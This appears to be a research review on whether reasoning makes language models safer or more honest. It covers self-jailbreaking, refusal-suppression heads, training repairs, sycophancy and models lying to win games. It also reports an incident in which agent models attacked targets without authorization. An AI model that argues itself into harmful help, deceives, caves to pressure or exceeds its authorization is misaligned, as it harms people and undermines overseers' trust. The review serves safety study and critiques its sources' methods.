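In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow safety rules and resist attempts to bypass them. But it attributes Astra's high refusal rates on jailbreaks to robustness training, and it discusses those results by model, not by reasoning effort setting. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI also attributes this improvement to new training methods. Comparing two differently trained models can't show whether either would refuse more or less if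 it reasoned for longer.

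## Models that recognise a harmful request and then comply

A reasoning model can write that a request is dangerous and then help with it anyway. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for the point where such models stop heading towards a refusal. In several poorly aligned models, a probe's estimate of how likely the model was to refuse rose as the model reasoned, held steady, and then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the reply.

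### A refusal score that drops at the end

The probe is a logistic regression on the last layer's internal state $h_j$ at token $j$:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid h_j) = \sigma(w^\top h_j + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability, which Yin and colleagues call the refusal score. They trained the probe at a single position, the last token of the fixed text that closes the reasoning. The examples of refusal were harmful requests from AdvBench that the model had refused, with a phrase such as "I cannot" near the start of its reply. The examples of compliance were ordinary answers to harmless requests. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

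Yin and colleagues ran this probe over every token of the prompt and the reasoning. During the steady stretch, scores on harmful requests were about as high for the poorly aligned models as for well-aligned models from the same families. The poorly aligned models' scores then fell at the closing text, with larger drops in deeper layers. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which were better aligned, showed little or no drop, and in some cases their scores rose at the end.

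The closing text is nearly identical in every reply, but it produced no such drop on harmless requests. Something in the earlier text must therefore cause the difference, which suggests that the attention heads carrying that text forward are involved.

### The heads behind the drop

To find the heads responsible, Yin and colleagues took each head's output at the closing text, set the other heads in its layer to zero, and gave the result to the probe. Most heads had little effect on the score, but a small number, scattered through the deeper layers, pushed it strongly towards compliance. Yin and colleagues call these refusal suppression heads.

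Switching off the top 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, which is not very surprising, since the probe had selected those heads. Switching off 3% brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%, which is better evidence. Before any change, two of the models, both trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, had rates of 19 to 38%, depending on the test.

The heads influence what the model writes, but it is less clear how specifically they control refusal, because the paper does not report over-refusal or compare these heads with randomly chosen ones. A model without the heads it needs to read the request might refuse everything, or write something too vague to count as harmful. Yin and colleagues warn that removing many heads can make the text incoherent, and that other parts of a model may compensate for the missing ones.

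They also cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing text early. The drop shrank and the model refused more often. Their account of the heads suggests that this happens because a shorter chain contains less material for the heads to carry into the reply. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) gives a simpler reason, that a model that doesn't reason can't reason its way into complying. Cutting off the reasoning may also make a model behave more like the ordinary chat model it was built from, and those models usually refuse.

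### Arguments for complying

Yong and Bach studied nine open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, most of them trained to reason on maths, science or code. They gave each model 313 plainly harmful requests and 500 tokens for its reasoning. The reasoning models helped with 60 to 95% of the requests, although this count is generous because it includes replies with only one useful detail. The models they were built from helped with fewer than 5%.

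In 20 to 60% of the harmful replies, the model's reasoning contained at least one sentence explaining why the request was acceptable after all, even though nobody had tried to trick the model. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. One of the models had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and none of them contained the phrases typical of self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical".

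Yong and Bach sort the arguments into six kinds. The model assumes the user means well, treats the request as hypothetical, points to a possible benefit of helping, speculates that the law allows an exception, or decides the purpose is educational or fictional. Among 100 chains they classified by hand, the first three were among the most common, though the mix varied by model.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models, using 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. In 57 to 59% of these cases, the model reasoned that a warning or disclaimer would make the answer acceptable. In 37 to 41% it reinterpreted the user's intent as harmless, and in 2 to 5% it used faulty logic.

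Mao and colleagues attribute 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's harmful replies to self-jailbreaking, far above Yong and Bach's 20 to 60%. Much of the gap comes from how they define the term. Mao and colleagues include cases where the model decides to comply but add a warning, which is a poor policy but not an argument that the request is harmless. Excluding those cases lowers the figure for DeepSeek-R1 to about 40%, within Yong and Bach's range. The prompts also differ. Many disguised requests already include an innocent story, so a model may only be accepting the attacker's excuse.

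### Whether the argument changes the decision

A model's argument for complying might cause it to comply, or the model might write the argument because it was already going to comply. Yong and Bach tested this on 102 chains they had labelled by hand. They regenerated each self-jailbreaking sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. They then compared how the original and regenerated sentences moved the model's internal state along two directions, one for compliance and one for how harmful the request seems.

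| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the sentence was the same in both versions, so the sentence caused the shift in the model's internal state. But the comparison didn't test whether the sentence changed the model's decision. That would require letting the model finish many times from each version and comparing how often it refused.

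In a separate experiment, Yong and Bach pushed the model's state back towards "harmful" after the excuse, and the model refused more often. This shows that a stronger sense of harm can produce a refusal, but not that a weakened sense of harm caused the original compliance, because the push might make a model refuse for many reasons.

Later evidence suggests that models can often comply with harmful requests without first producing an argument for doing so. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of GPT-OSS-20B to follow written rules, including one against helping people cause serious harm. They then rewarded both these versions and the original model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The rule-trained models learned to do this more slowly, but eventually gave harmful answers about as often as the original. The reasoning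 included an argument that the rules didn't apply in 92% of the rule-trained models' harmful answers, compared with 34% of the original model's.

The two kinds of model behaved about equally badly, but the models not trained on rules mostly did so without trying to justify it. The simplest explanation is that the rewards produced the compliance, and training on rules gave the model rules to explain away. Reminding the rule-trained models of their rules, in the prompt or at the start of their reasoning, still left refusals far below their earlier level.

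Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Backfires*, offer another explanation that doesn't require the model to argue itself into complying. They found that training on certain patterns of reasoning entangles reasoning with safety in the neurons most important for safe behaviour, and that more entanglement goes with more forgetting of earlier training. Yong and Bach reject simple forgetting as the explanation because their models still call the requests harmful. But a model could lose some of its tendency to refuse harmful requests and still recognise them.

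Models do not always consider harm before causing it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined current models working as agents, following a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. In runs where they attacked a target without authorization, models explicitly discussed harm to real people or systems in their reasoning 11 to 57% of the time, depending on the model. They often added that the target was only simulated. Every model also attacked in many runs without raising the possibility of real harm at all, so the text of those runs contained no safe early judgment to reverse.

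### Does thinking cause the harm?

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (a different group from the makers of Ouro) trained two chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 harmless examples of long reasoning about maths, code and general problems. The trained models sometimes reasoned at length before replying and sometimes replied at once. The table shows the results on 300 harmful requests, with counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

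| Model | Harmful replies before training | After training, with extended thinking | After training, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30 of 300 (10.0%) | 58 of 139 (41.7%) | 3 of 161 (1.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 of 300 (13.3%) | 71 of 181 (39.2%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training weakens safety mainly in replies where it triggers extended thinking. But the models themselves determined when to think. A model that opens with an apology has already refused and has no need to start thinking, so the replies without thinking are mostly immediate refusals.

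The figures from before the training support this suspicion. The smaller model never used extended thinking then, but it still gave 30 harmful replies. After the training, it gave only three harmful replies without thinking. If those three were among the original 30, the other 27 must have been to requests that later triggered thinking. That group would therefore already have had a harmful reply rate of 19% before the model could think at length, compared with 2% for the rest. The same calculation for the larger model gives 19% and 4%. The real overlap might be smaller, but a large part of the gap could come from the requests themselves.

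This would not explain everything, because the total number of harmful replies to the same requests rose from 30 to 61 in one model and from 40 to 76 in the other, so the training did make both models less safe. It is unclear how much of that rise came from thinking and how much from other changes the training made to the weights.

A fairer comparison is to run the same requests with thinking on and off. Mao and colleagues did this with 2,000 harmful prompts and found that thinking raised the rate of harmful replies from 35.4% to 41.4% in Qwen3-8B, from 32.3% to 35.6% in Qwen3-14B and from 30.9% to 41.5% in Qwen3-32B. These increases of 3 to 11 points are more believable as an effect of thinking than a gap of 35 or 40. However, Qwen3's developers trained these models to work in both modes, so the effect could be larger or smaller in the different models that Zhu and colleagues tested.

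The damage is also far from universal, so Yong and Bach overstate the case when they describe self-jailbreaking as a universal phenomenon. In the same study, neither of two training runs made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model less safe, and after training it used extended thinking on only one of the 300 requests. Gemma 3 4B's harmful replies on this test fell from 12.7% to 5.0%, and Ministral 3 3B became slightly safer, though both got worse at competition maths.

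### Training repairs

All four groups that looked for a remedy through training found one that sharply reduced harmful replies, at least on their own tests.

| Repair | Safety examples | Model | Test | Harmful replies before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, largest drops | 700 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | JailbreakBench | 31.2% | 3.0% |
| | | | WildJailbreak | 38.0% | 6.0% |
| Yong and Bach, mixed training | 50 | s1.1-7B | StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 4.9% |
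| | | | WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% |
| Mao and colleagues, rewritten reasoning | about 14,000 | Qwen3-32B | StrongREJECT | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| | | | WildJailbreak | 35.2% | 3.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues, penalty | 0 | Qwen2.5-7B | HEx-PHI | 25.3% | 11.3% |

From a pool of 40,000 harmful requests, Yin and colleagues trained only on the 700 whose refusal scores fell most between the steady stretch and the end. Training on the whole pool did slightly better, bringing both rates for this model down to 1.0%, but it lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 2.5 points, compared with 0.7 when training on the 700.

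Yin and colleagues compared their method of choosing examples with two other ways of filtering the pool, which kept about 5,600 and 21,600 examples, but not with 700 examples picked at random. This is a serious omission because Yong and Bach undid most of the damage on direct requests by adding just 50 randomly chosen safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train their model. Yong and Bach's examples contained careful reasoning about written policies and were part of the original training, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a small random sample might have worked nearly as well for Yin and colleagues.

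After Yong and Bach's safety training, about 37% of the reasoning chains that ended safely still contained excuses. These chains included a harmless reading of the request but ended in refusal, which is another sign that excuses alone don't determine whether a model complies. The training was less effective against disguised requests. For a Llama model, using the full set of 1,000 safety examples instead of 50 lowered the rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak only from 24.6% to 21.4%.

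Mao and colleagues corrected the reasoning itself. One version of their method rewrites only what comes after the model notices the risk. Another keeps the whole flawed chain, adds a passage in which the model checks and corrects itself, and trains only on that passage and the reply. Training Qwen3-8B on the flawed chain as well raised the rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak from 8.0% to 22.4%.

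Zhu and colleagues used no safety examples during training. They first computed a safety direction $\hat{S}_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, by averaging the difference between the model's states after a refusal and after a compliant reply to the same 520 harmful requests. While the model learned to reason, they penalized any movement along this direction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|} \sum_{\ell \in M} \left[(h_\ell^{\text{new}} - h_\ell^{\text{old}}) \cdot \hat{S}_\ell\right]^2$$

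Here $M$ is the set of penalized layers, $h_\ell^{\text{old}}$ and $h_\ell^{\text{new}}$ are the states before and after training, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. For the larger model, penalizing five middle layers was enough. For the smaller one, the movement persisted in later layers until the penalty covered 14 layers.

After the repair, the smaller model thought before every reply and only 10% of its replies were harmful, but this is weak evidence that thinking can be safe. Of its 300 replies, only 88 were clear cases of reasoning followed by refusal. In another 181, the model got stuck in repetitive reasoning. The paper counts all 181 as refusals, although in 56 of them the model produced some harmful material before it ran out of tokens. The larger model's repair worked mostly by making extended thinking rarer (18% of replies, down from 60%). When that model did think, 42%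 of its replies were still harmful.

The strength of the penalty also had an erratic effect on the smaller model. Its rate of harmful replies was 7.7% at the weakest setting, 18.0% at a setting ten times stronger and 10.0% at the setting the paper adopted. Single training runs vary so much that the exact figure means little.

The main tests of all four repairs leave out over-refusal. In earlier experiments by Ri and colleagues, no retraining method lowered both kinds of error, which is a reason to measure over-refusal before calling any of these models repaired.

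### What the probes measure

The steady high scores in the middle of the reasoning may show only that the model is discussing a dangerous topic, though Yin and colleagues interpret them as an intention to refuse. Every refusal in their training data followed a harmful request, and every compliant answer followed a harmless one, so the probe could tell the two apart by detecting a dangerous topic. At the closing text, the model's state also has to determine the first words of the reply, so the score there may reflect whether those words will be an apology. The drop could then mark a change in what the probe detects.

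The shortened chains support this doubt. Longer chains led to fewer refusals, so a score that measured what the model would do if stopped at each point should have fallen as the reasoning went on, but the score held steady until the end.

Yong and Bach ran into a similar problem. They computed their direction for perceived harm from the tokens of the model's responses and again from the tokens of the prompts. Before reasoning began, their main model seemed to perceive the harmful requests as safe by the first version but as strongly unsafe by the second. In the chain they examined sentence by sentence, the scores from both versions fell at the main excuses. Changes in the score within a chain may therefore be more reliable than its level, but they are still hard to interpret when the position also differs, as it does at the closing text.

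The evidence that models still recognize harm has its own weaknesses. Yong and Bach's models labelled 95 to 99% of the harmful requests "unsafe" when asked, but the test contained no harmless requests, so a model that always said "unsafe" would have scored 100%. A probe in Zhu and colleagues' study separated harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy after the reasoning training, but the two sets came from different sources and covered different subjects, which makes them easy to tell apart. The evidence seems sufficient to show that models can detect dangerous topics, but it is much weaker for the claim that they weigh the danger when they decide whether to comply.

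Zhu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict whether the model would refuse, using only harmful requests so that it couldn't succeed just by detecting a harmful topic. Before the reasoning training, the probe was more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, but afterward it was not. They infer that the model no longer acts on what it recognises. However, the models still refused about three quarters or more of the harmful requests. A probe can also rank requests usefully by how likely the model is to refuse them without beating a rule that is right 80% of the time, so its failure doesn't prove that the model's internal state no longer predicted the decision.

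### A late reversal or an early decision

The late drop can be consistent with the finding that a probe can often predict refusal from the first token of the reasoning. Ri and colleagues found that runs heading for refusal and runs heading for compliance are harder to tell apart in the middle of the reasoning than at either end. If both groups discuss the danger in the middle, both will get high scores from Yin and colleagues' probe there. At the end, scores drop only in the runs heading for compliance. The drop would then reveal a decision made earlier.

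Results from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models that Yin and colleagues repaired, give this idea some support. When Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model keep reasoning about requests it might either refuse or comply with, its opening sentence often determined the outcome. Yin and colleagues got more refusals by cutting the reasoning off. Together, the two results suggest that after a few sentences the model may already be on course to comply, although it would still refuse if it had to answer at once. Further reasoning would then produce a genuine and predictable reversal from refusal to compliance.

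The two studies used different requests, so this remains a guess. To test it, an experimenter could take the models that show the drop and give them harmful requests that they sometimes refuse. After the first sentence of reasoning, and again after each tenth of the reasoning, the experimenter would sample many replies with the model forced to answer at once and many with it allowed to continue. If the outcome is fixed early and the reasoning does not change it, the two refusal rates should match from the first sentence onwards. If the reasoning overturns an early refusal, the forced answers should refuse much more often at first, and the difference should shrink as the reasoning continues.

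Cutting the chain of thought short might itself encourage refusals, so the test needs a control in which the model gets equally long reasoning that only restates the request. Another run could switch off the suppression heads only at the closing text. If forced answers favoured refusal until late in the chain, and switching off the heads restored refusals after the full reasoning, the heads would be producing the reversal. Harmless requests that sound dangerous should go through the same procedure, to check for over-refusal.

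## Whether reasoning makes models more or less honest

A model that recognises a dangerous request and then helps with it acts against its own assessment. Similarly, a dishonest model states something that its own information contradicts. A false statement that matches the model's information is inaccurate but not dishonest.

An experiment needs separate evidence of what a model believes to tell a dishonest reply from an honest mistake. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the MASK benchmark, which makes this distinction using more than 1,500 test cases. MASK first uses plain questions to establish what the model believes. It then gives the model a reason to lie, such as instructions to promote a false story, and checks whether the model contradicts its earlier answers.

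*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce invented answers. Sometimes a model kept making up false details to support a wrong first answer. Accuracy scores can't show whether the model had information that contradicted those details, so counting wrong answers isn't enough to judge its honesty.

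### Advice when honesty is costly

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and the user can either accept the praise or correct the manager and lose a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. They tested the open models Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Olmo 3 (7 billion), as well as Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The open models either chose an option at once or first reasoned for one, four, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length.

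Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty required a larger sacrifice. Reasoning could therefore turn a deceptive choice into an honest one in at most about 20% of cases. It made honesty more likely in most cases, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Reasoning also helped Gemini 3 Flash, but the effort setting made almost no difference.

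Yuan and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Valerio Capraro and others, in which people were more honest under time pressure. But those people were deciding how to act in a game, while the models were advising someone else, who would bear the consequences. This difference in task may explain the contrasting results better than any difference between people and models.

The study measures whether a model recommends honesty, which is different from whether the model itself is honest. A model that sincerely advises a user to lie has answered the user honestly. The labels can also be debatable. In one dilemma, a babysitter secretly gives a vegetarian couple's child a chicken sandwich, and the parents ask who ate it. The "honest" option is to say that the child did, which puts the blame on the child. Gemma 3 27B recommended the lie, mainly to protect the child from punishment.

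### Whether deceptive answers are less stable

Yuan and colleagues explain the rise in honesty by proposing that deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of a model's internal states than honest ones. In their account, a model moves through these states as it reasons, and tends to leave the deceptive regions and settle in the honest ones. They tested this by rewording the dilemmas, rerunning the reasoning with different random choices, and adding noise to the internal states at every token. Deceptive answers changed much more often than honest ones in all three tests.

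The same pattern would appear if deceptive answers were rarer. Suppose a model gives 80 honest and 20 deceptive answers to 100 dilemmas, and on a second run eight answers change in each direction. That is 40% of the deceptive answers but only 10% of the honest ones, although the model is as honest as before.

This holds even if the dilemmas differ widely. Let $p$ be the probability of an honest answer to a given dilemma, and suppose the model answers each dilemma twice, independently. On average, $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ of the answers change in each direction, so

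$$\frac{\text{change rate of deceptive answers}}{\text{change rate of honest answers}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]\,/\,\mathbb{E}[1-p]}{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]\,/\,\mathbb{E}[p]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p]}{1-\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

If 80% of answers are honest, honesty rises only when deceptive answers change more than four times as often as honest ones, so a higher change rate among deceptive answers does not by itself explain the effect of reasoning. The noise test may also be less independent than it looks. Noise added once, just before an immediate answer, mostly had no effect. Noise added at every token probably changes the wording of the reasoning, which makes the test much like another rerun.

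Yuan and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took pairs of internal states from just before the final choice, moved in small steps from one state to the other, and checked whether the model would make the same choice all the way. Gemma 3 12B did so for every pair of honest states and 84% of deceptive pairs. Olmo 3 did so for 100% of honest pairs and 50% of deceptive pairs. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B did so for all pairs of both kinds, and a modest difference appeared only after noise was added. The honest and deceptive regions therefore seem to differ in some models, but this doesn't show that the difference causes the rise in honesty.

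A further argument for the account is weaker than it seems. Yuan and colleagues say that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain the effect, because another model struggled to predict deceptive recommendations from it. That model correctly identified 53% of the reasoning chains that led to deceptive advice, which the paper describes as no better than chance. But it wrongly predicted deception for only 3% of the chains that led to honest advice. In a balanced sample, about 95% of its predictions of deception would be right, so the reasoning contained a good deal of information about the outcome.

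They also found little overlap between the dilemmas on which reasoning made different models honest, and concluded that the dilemma matters less than each model's peculiarities. On average, 17% of the dilemmas that changed in either of two models changed in both. If each model had changed a random 20% of its answers, the overlap would have been about 11%, so the dilemmas seem to matter somewhat.

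A simpler possibility is that reasoning makes answers less random. The models tended to favour whichever option came last, and reasoning reduced this bias. If a model usually prefers honesty but its immediate answers are noisy, reducing the noise will make its answers honest more often. Dilemmas in which the model usually prefers a kind lie would test this, since reasoning should make it less honest there. The instruction to reason also has an effect, because in many of the cases where reasoning changed the answer, the model had already switched before it wrote any reasoning. Extra computation therefore can't explain the whole gain in honesty.

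### Right reasoning followed by a wrong reply

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* found that a model can reach the right answer in its reasoning and then give the user a wrong one. In the main experiment, Qwen3-32B answered 700 four-option general-knowledge questions. The user then challenged each answer eight times without evidence, for example by asking "Are you sure?", claiming to be an expert or suggesting a particular wrong answer. A judge model read only the reasoning and reported which answer the reasoning reached.

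On one question about where tonsil tissue is found, the model first gave the right answer, C. When the user asked whether it was sure, the model again concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but it replied with D.

The paper sorts each round by whether the reasoning is right and whether the reply is right, and it calls right reasoning with a wrong reply "unfaithful capitulation". Among replies that had just turned wrong for the first time, the reasoning was still right in 50.7% of cases with thinking on and 12.8% with it off, which is the 38-point gap the paper reports.

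The 38-point gap covers only the answers that changed, and thinking made such changes much rarer. It therefore does not mean that thinking makes a model 38 points more likely to give an answer that contradicts its own conclusion. The last two rows below combine the paper's figures.

| Share of initially right answers | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Turned wrong under pressure | 12.0% | 30.1% |
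| Turned wrong while the reasoning was still right | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Turned wrong without right reasoning | 5.9% | 26.2% |

Thinking slightly increased the number of replies that contradicted right reasoning, but it prevented far more failures in which the reasoning itself was wrong. Most of the gap comes from this reduction. The format also matters, because a model that writes little before its answer has little reasoning to contradict. When Gemma 4 reasoned within its visible reply, the reasoning was still right in only 19 to 22% of first failures, although these figures are based on 21 and nine cases.

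The labels seem reasonably reliable. In 100 cases of unfaithful capitulation, a second judge, GPT-4o, found the same answer in the reasoning in 86, no clear answer in 13 and a different answer in one. The size of the gap is less certain, because an earlier version of the experiment, with a fixed order of challenges and a different judge, gave 69% and 23% for the same model.

To find out where the wrong reply comes from, the researchers measured the probability of each answer letter immediately after the reasoning. The right letter was the most probable in 84% of the cases of unfaithful capitulation. They conclude that something overrides these probabilities before the model produces the letter. But a language model draws each token directly from its probabilities, so either it drew a less probable letter by chance, or the probabilities were different when it wrote the original reply.

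Chance alone might explain the number of failures. If the model had a 0.8% probability of sampling a wrong answer letter in each round, about 6% of right answers would turn wrong over eight rounds, which matches the table. However, the failures were concentrated in rounds where the user suggested a specific wrong answer, so pressure probably made them more likely. These replies are dishonest in the sense that they contradict the model's conclusion, but they don't look like an attempt to mislead.

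On the general-knowledge questions, the researchers tried to repair replies by rewriting them to match the reasoning. Of these rewrites, 56% made a right answer wrong and 13% corrected a wrong one. When a user presses the model to accept a suggestion, the reasoning often discusses that suggestion too, and the rewritten reply may adopt it.

### When the reasoning yields too

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, found almost no such split between reasoning and final answer in five models that reason about images, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly, then had a user assert a wrong answer. The models gave in to the user in their reasoning and in their final answers at rates that differed by an average of only 1.4 percentage points, and by 0.8 points when the challenge came in a second turn. The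 study found no consistent relationship between reasoning length and flattery.

The difference in judging may explain much of the disagreement with *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*. Islam and colleagues' judges saw the final answer when they assessed the reasoning, so a wrong answer could make the reasoning look more compliant. They also counted reasoning as flattery if it made concessions to the user, even if it did not reach the user's answer.

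Islam and colleagues also replaced the reasoning in some of the worst cases with the model's own correct reasoning from before the challenge, while leaving the user's wrong claim in the prompt. On maths problems with figures, this made 79.2% of the answers right again, which suggests that a model usually follows the reasoning it is given. On medical images, it restored only 31.4%. A control in which the model tried again without the replacement would show how many answers would have recovered anyway.

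Those medical questions had yes-or-no answers, which makes honesty harder to judge because a model can often guess correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 94 of 150 correctly before any pressure. A model that could reliably answer 38 and guessed the other 112 would get about the same score, with 56 of its right answers due to luck. Accepting a user's correction to a guessed answer could be reasonable, but the model would be dishonest if it claimed to see evidence in the image that it had not found.

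### Flattery with and without reasoning

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six older models. Each prompt included a wrong suggestion, presented as either the user's own opinion or a Stanford professor's. The table shows how often a model adopted the suggestion on factual and maths questions it had answered correctly without one.

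| Model | User's opinion, direct answer | User's opinion, with reasoning | Professor's view, direct answer | Professor's view, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
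| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

Reasoning reduced flattery in five of the six models, often by more than half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a clear exception, and its rate doubled when the suggestion came from the user. (The comparison means less for o3-mini, which reasons internally even when it gives a direct answer.)

On questions without a correct answer, such as whether to report a colleague, the results depend on who makes the suggestion. When it came from the professor, reasoning removed flattery in 4,229 cases across the six models and introduced it in 551. When it came from the user, reasoning removed flattery in 1,705 cases and introduced it in 1,834. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounts for 615 of the new cases and seven of the removed ones.

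Some of those new cases may not be flattery. Feng and colleagues use the model's direct answer without a suggestion as their baseline, and many of the questions have only two options. If reasoning alone changes the model's answer to a two-option question, the new answer has to be the one the user suggested. A fairer baseline would be the model's answer after reasoning without a suggestion.

In three of the models, Feng and colleagues also tracked which answer the internal states favoured during the reasoning. Where reasoning introduced flattery, these states at first favoured the model's original answer and gradually shifted to the suggested one. This is consistent with a reversal, but some shift was inevitable because the researchers chose cases that ended with the suggested answer. In the written reasoning, the most common pattern on factual and maths questions was an abrupt switch, where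 the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and the model then gave the suggested one.

Other work also suggests that reasoning usually helps models hold their position. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) had models try to persuade each other and found that thinking generally made a model harder to persuade. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) proposes that repeated pressure causes "reasoning fatigue", citing 94 cases of fatigue in Claude 4.5 and 94 conversations in which its answer went back and forth. But the paper treats such wavering as a sign of fatigue, so the matching counts are not evidence that fatigue causes wavering.

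### Lying to win

Evidence that reasoning increases deception comes mainly from competitive games. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models choose between two moves and then send the other player a message about their choice. In the main game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player can benefit from misleading the other. Nobody told the models to lie. The design separates honesty from accuracy because a model that has just chosen A has no factual uncertainty when it writes that it chose B.

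Eleven of the 18 models misreported their moves significantly more often when the other player had yet to choose than when the message came too late to affect that choice. The versions of Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small trained to reason misreported their moves substantially more often than the ordinary versions. The highest rates were around 50%, as random messages would also produce, but random messages would not become more accurate when lying stopped being useful.

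This comparison is between differently trained models, so it can't show what would happen if the same model reasoned for longer. Taylor and Bergen found that four reasoning models wrote more before a false message than before a true one, but the lying may have caused the extra length rather than the reverse. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model told to lie first works out the truth and then takes the extra step of looking for a false answer.

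Reminding the models that "lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced false messages in eight of the 18, including both models trained to reason. Their deception looks more like bluffing in a game that seems to allow it than a consistent willingness to mislead.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied lies that a model tells on instruction, and found that larger models and better reasoners are better at them. They define the rate of lying as

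$$P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent})$$

where the intent comes from the prompt. This counts any wrong answer as a lie, so for one test they used only questions that the model nearly always answered correctly when it had no reason to lie.

They also found that removing computation can make a model answer truthfully. Chat models process a few fixed formatting tokens between a user's question and the reply. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to lie about the capital of Australia, candidate lies such as "Sydney" appeared in its middle layers at these tokens. Switching off the feed-forward blocks there, in roughly the first 15 layers, often made the model tell the truth. However, this may simply have kept the model from processing the instruction to lie. The experiment shows that the model needs this computation to lie on instruction, not that further reasoning leads it to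 choose to lie.

A model's skill at lying can also differ from its willingness to lie. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high for honesty on MASK but won about as often as the average model when they played impostors in a game.

### Different kinds of dishonesty

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they count different things as dishonest.

| Study | What it counts as dishonest | Result |
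|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Advising someone to deceive | Less common with reasoning |
| *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* | A reply that contradicts right reasoning | Slightly more common with thinking, though far fewer answers turn wrong |
| Feng and colleagues | Adopting a suggested answer | Less common on factual and maths questions in five of six models |
| Islam and colleagues | Giving up a right answer about an image | No consistent link with length |
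| Taylor and Bergen | Misreporting one's own move in a game | More common in two models trained to reason |
| Huan and colleagues | Giving a false answer on instruction | Better reasoners do it more successfully |

Reasoning seems to help a model stick to an answer it can work out for itself, but also to help it lie more effectively when a lie serves its task. An operator who wants honest replies would therefore have little reason to shorten the reasoning on factual questions. There is more reason for concern when a model negotiates or competes on someone's behalf, but no experiment covered here has varied the length of one model's reasoning in such a setting and measured how often it lies.

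## Stopping a model when its internal confidence is high

If extra computation sometimes leads a model to abandon a right answer, an obvious remedy is to stop it once its internal confidence is high. Developers want such stopping rules mainly because long reasoning is expensive. Several research groups also hope that stopping early will prevent reversals, but this is much harder to show than a saving in tokens.

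### How a halting rule works

Most halting rules for reasoning models follow four steps:

1. Choose the checkpoints, such as every 512 tokens, every paragraph break, or every point where the model writes a word like "wait".
2. Measure confidence at each checkpoint, either by forcing a short answer and averaging the probabilities of its tokens or by running a probe on the internal state.
3. Compare the confidence with a threshold, and let the model continue if it falls short.
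4. Once the confidence passes the threshold, end the reasoning and force a final answer.

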